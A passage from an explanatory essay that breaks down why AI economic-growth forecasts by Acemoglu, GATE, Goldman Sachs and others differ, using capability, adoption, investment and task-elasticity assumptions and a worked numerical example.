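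Cunningham had compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The two findings are compatible because they describe different people. The forecasts in Cunningham's table, which range from Acemoglu's to GATE's, assume very different AI. The surveyed economists mostly expected growth of 2% to 3%, and the researchers then asked them about identical scenarios. The survey is good evidence that agreement about AI progress would not produce agreement about growth, but it is weak evidence about what separates a typical economist from someone who expects 30% growth.

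### Disagreements that would remain

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the gap between forecasts to disagreement over whether AI will master hard tasks, whether the economy can absorb it, and whether it can automate research. Two forecasters who agreed on exactly what AI could do each year could still disagree about how tasks combine to produce output, how quickly firms adopt AI, and how much growth leads to further growth.

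AI's effect on innovation can matter as much as its direct effect on productivity. In a 2023 forecast that Cunningham summarises, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, this produces a one-time 18% rise in output. In another version, AI also speeds up innovation, which raises annual growth by one percentage point. After 20 years, the faster innovation has raised output by a further 22%, and its contribution keeps growing.

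*GATE* leaves out most research of this kind, partly because including it could make growth accelerate without limit, and a planner who expects infinite future consumption is very hard to model.

Investment can also increase the GDP gain from a fixed improvement in AI. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assume that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, or 16% in total. In their model, GDP ends up almost 30% higher, partly because firms invest more and gains in one industry spread to others.

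Adoption delays affect which years of AI progress matter to a forecast. If firms typically start using an ability five years after AI acquires it, output in 2035 depends on what AI could do in 2030. Two people with opposite views about progress in the early 2030s would then make the same forecast for 2035 and disagree only about later years.

It can also make forecasts look comparable when they cover different periods. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption. Its economists note that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the technical breakthroughs behind them. Acemoglu's forecast covers the next ten years, so the two forecasts may cover different decades.

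Evidence on adoption so far somewhat supports both sides. In an August 2026 report on a survey of 1,106 employed adults, Epoch AI found that one in five US workers had AI do work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. That share is high for such a new technology, but it doesn't measure how much work those people hand over. AI Frontiers reports that official surveys still put business use below 10% in most industries.

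Official growth figures may also miss part of AI's effect. Epoch AI estimates that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. That is more than the yearly boost that Acemoglu or Arnon expects from AI.

An AI company can also have a more capable model than anyone outside it can use. For example, it might hold back a finished model until it meets safety requirements. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four and a half months, a six-month delay means the company's best internal model can complete tasks about two and a half times as long as the model its customers use.

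In that case, a compute-centric model that assumes each AI system is released as soon as training ends would predict economic gains too early. The delay would not necessarily slow research, because a company can use an unreleased system in its own laboratory. Safety requirements could slow GDP growth for a while without slowing AI progress as much, unless they also restrict internal use or reduce the revenue that pays for the next system.

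### Why no single percentage can be right

The two tests at the start of this section lead to opposite conclusions about how much of the gap the capability assumption explains. Starting from Acemoglu's assumptions, stronger AI raises the result of his formula by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly 2% of the distance to 30% growth, so capability explains almost none of the gap. Starting from GATE's, holding AI capability fixed removes explosive growth entirely, so capability explains almost all of it.

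A smaller example shows why. Suppose AI does either 20% or 80% of the economy's work in unlimited quantity, and the elasticity between tasks is either 0.3 or two thirds. Using the bottleneck formula from earlier, with workers staying in their jobs and the gain spread over ten years, AI adds this much to annual growth:

| | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 20% of the work | 1.0% | 4.6% |
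| AI does 80% of the work | 7.1% | 38.0% |

Growth differs by 37 percentage points between the pessimistic and optimistic corners. Capability's share of that gap depends on whether we change capability or the elasticity first, and neither order is more correct. If we change capability first, growth rises from 1.0% to 7.1%, so capability accounts for 6.1 points, or about a sixth of the gap. If we change the elasticity first, capability then raises growth from 4.6% to 38.0%, which is 33.4 points, or nine tenths of the gap.

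Changing capability alone adds 6.1 points and changing the elasticity alone adds 3.6. The other 27.3 points appear only when both change, so they can't be attributed to either assumption alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the assumptions can be changed would attribute 53% of the total to capability, but this figure depends on splitting the 27.3 points equally between them and would differ with other elasticities. Adding adoption, investment and research would raise the number of possible orders from two to 120.

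The share of the disagreement that comes from the capability assumption also depends on which forecasts we compare. Acemoglu and Anthropic both hold AI at roughly its current level, so different views of future progress explain almost none of the seventeenfold gap between them. Korinek and Suh use the same model of the economy in all three of their scenarios, so the pace and extent of automation explain the whole difference between those scenarios.
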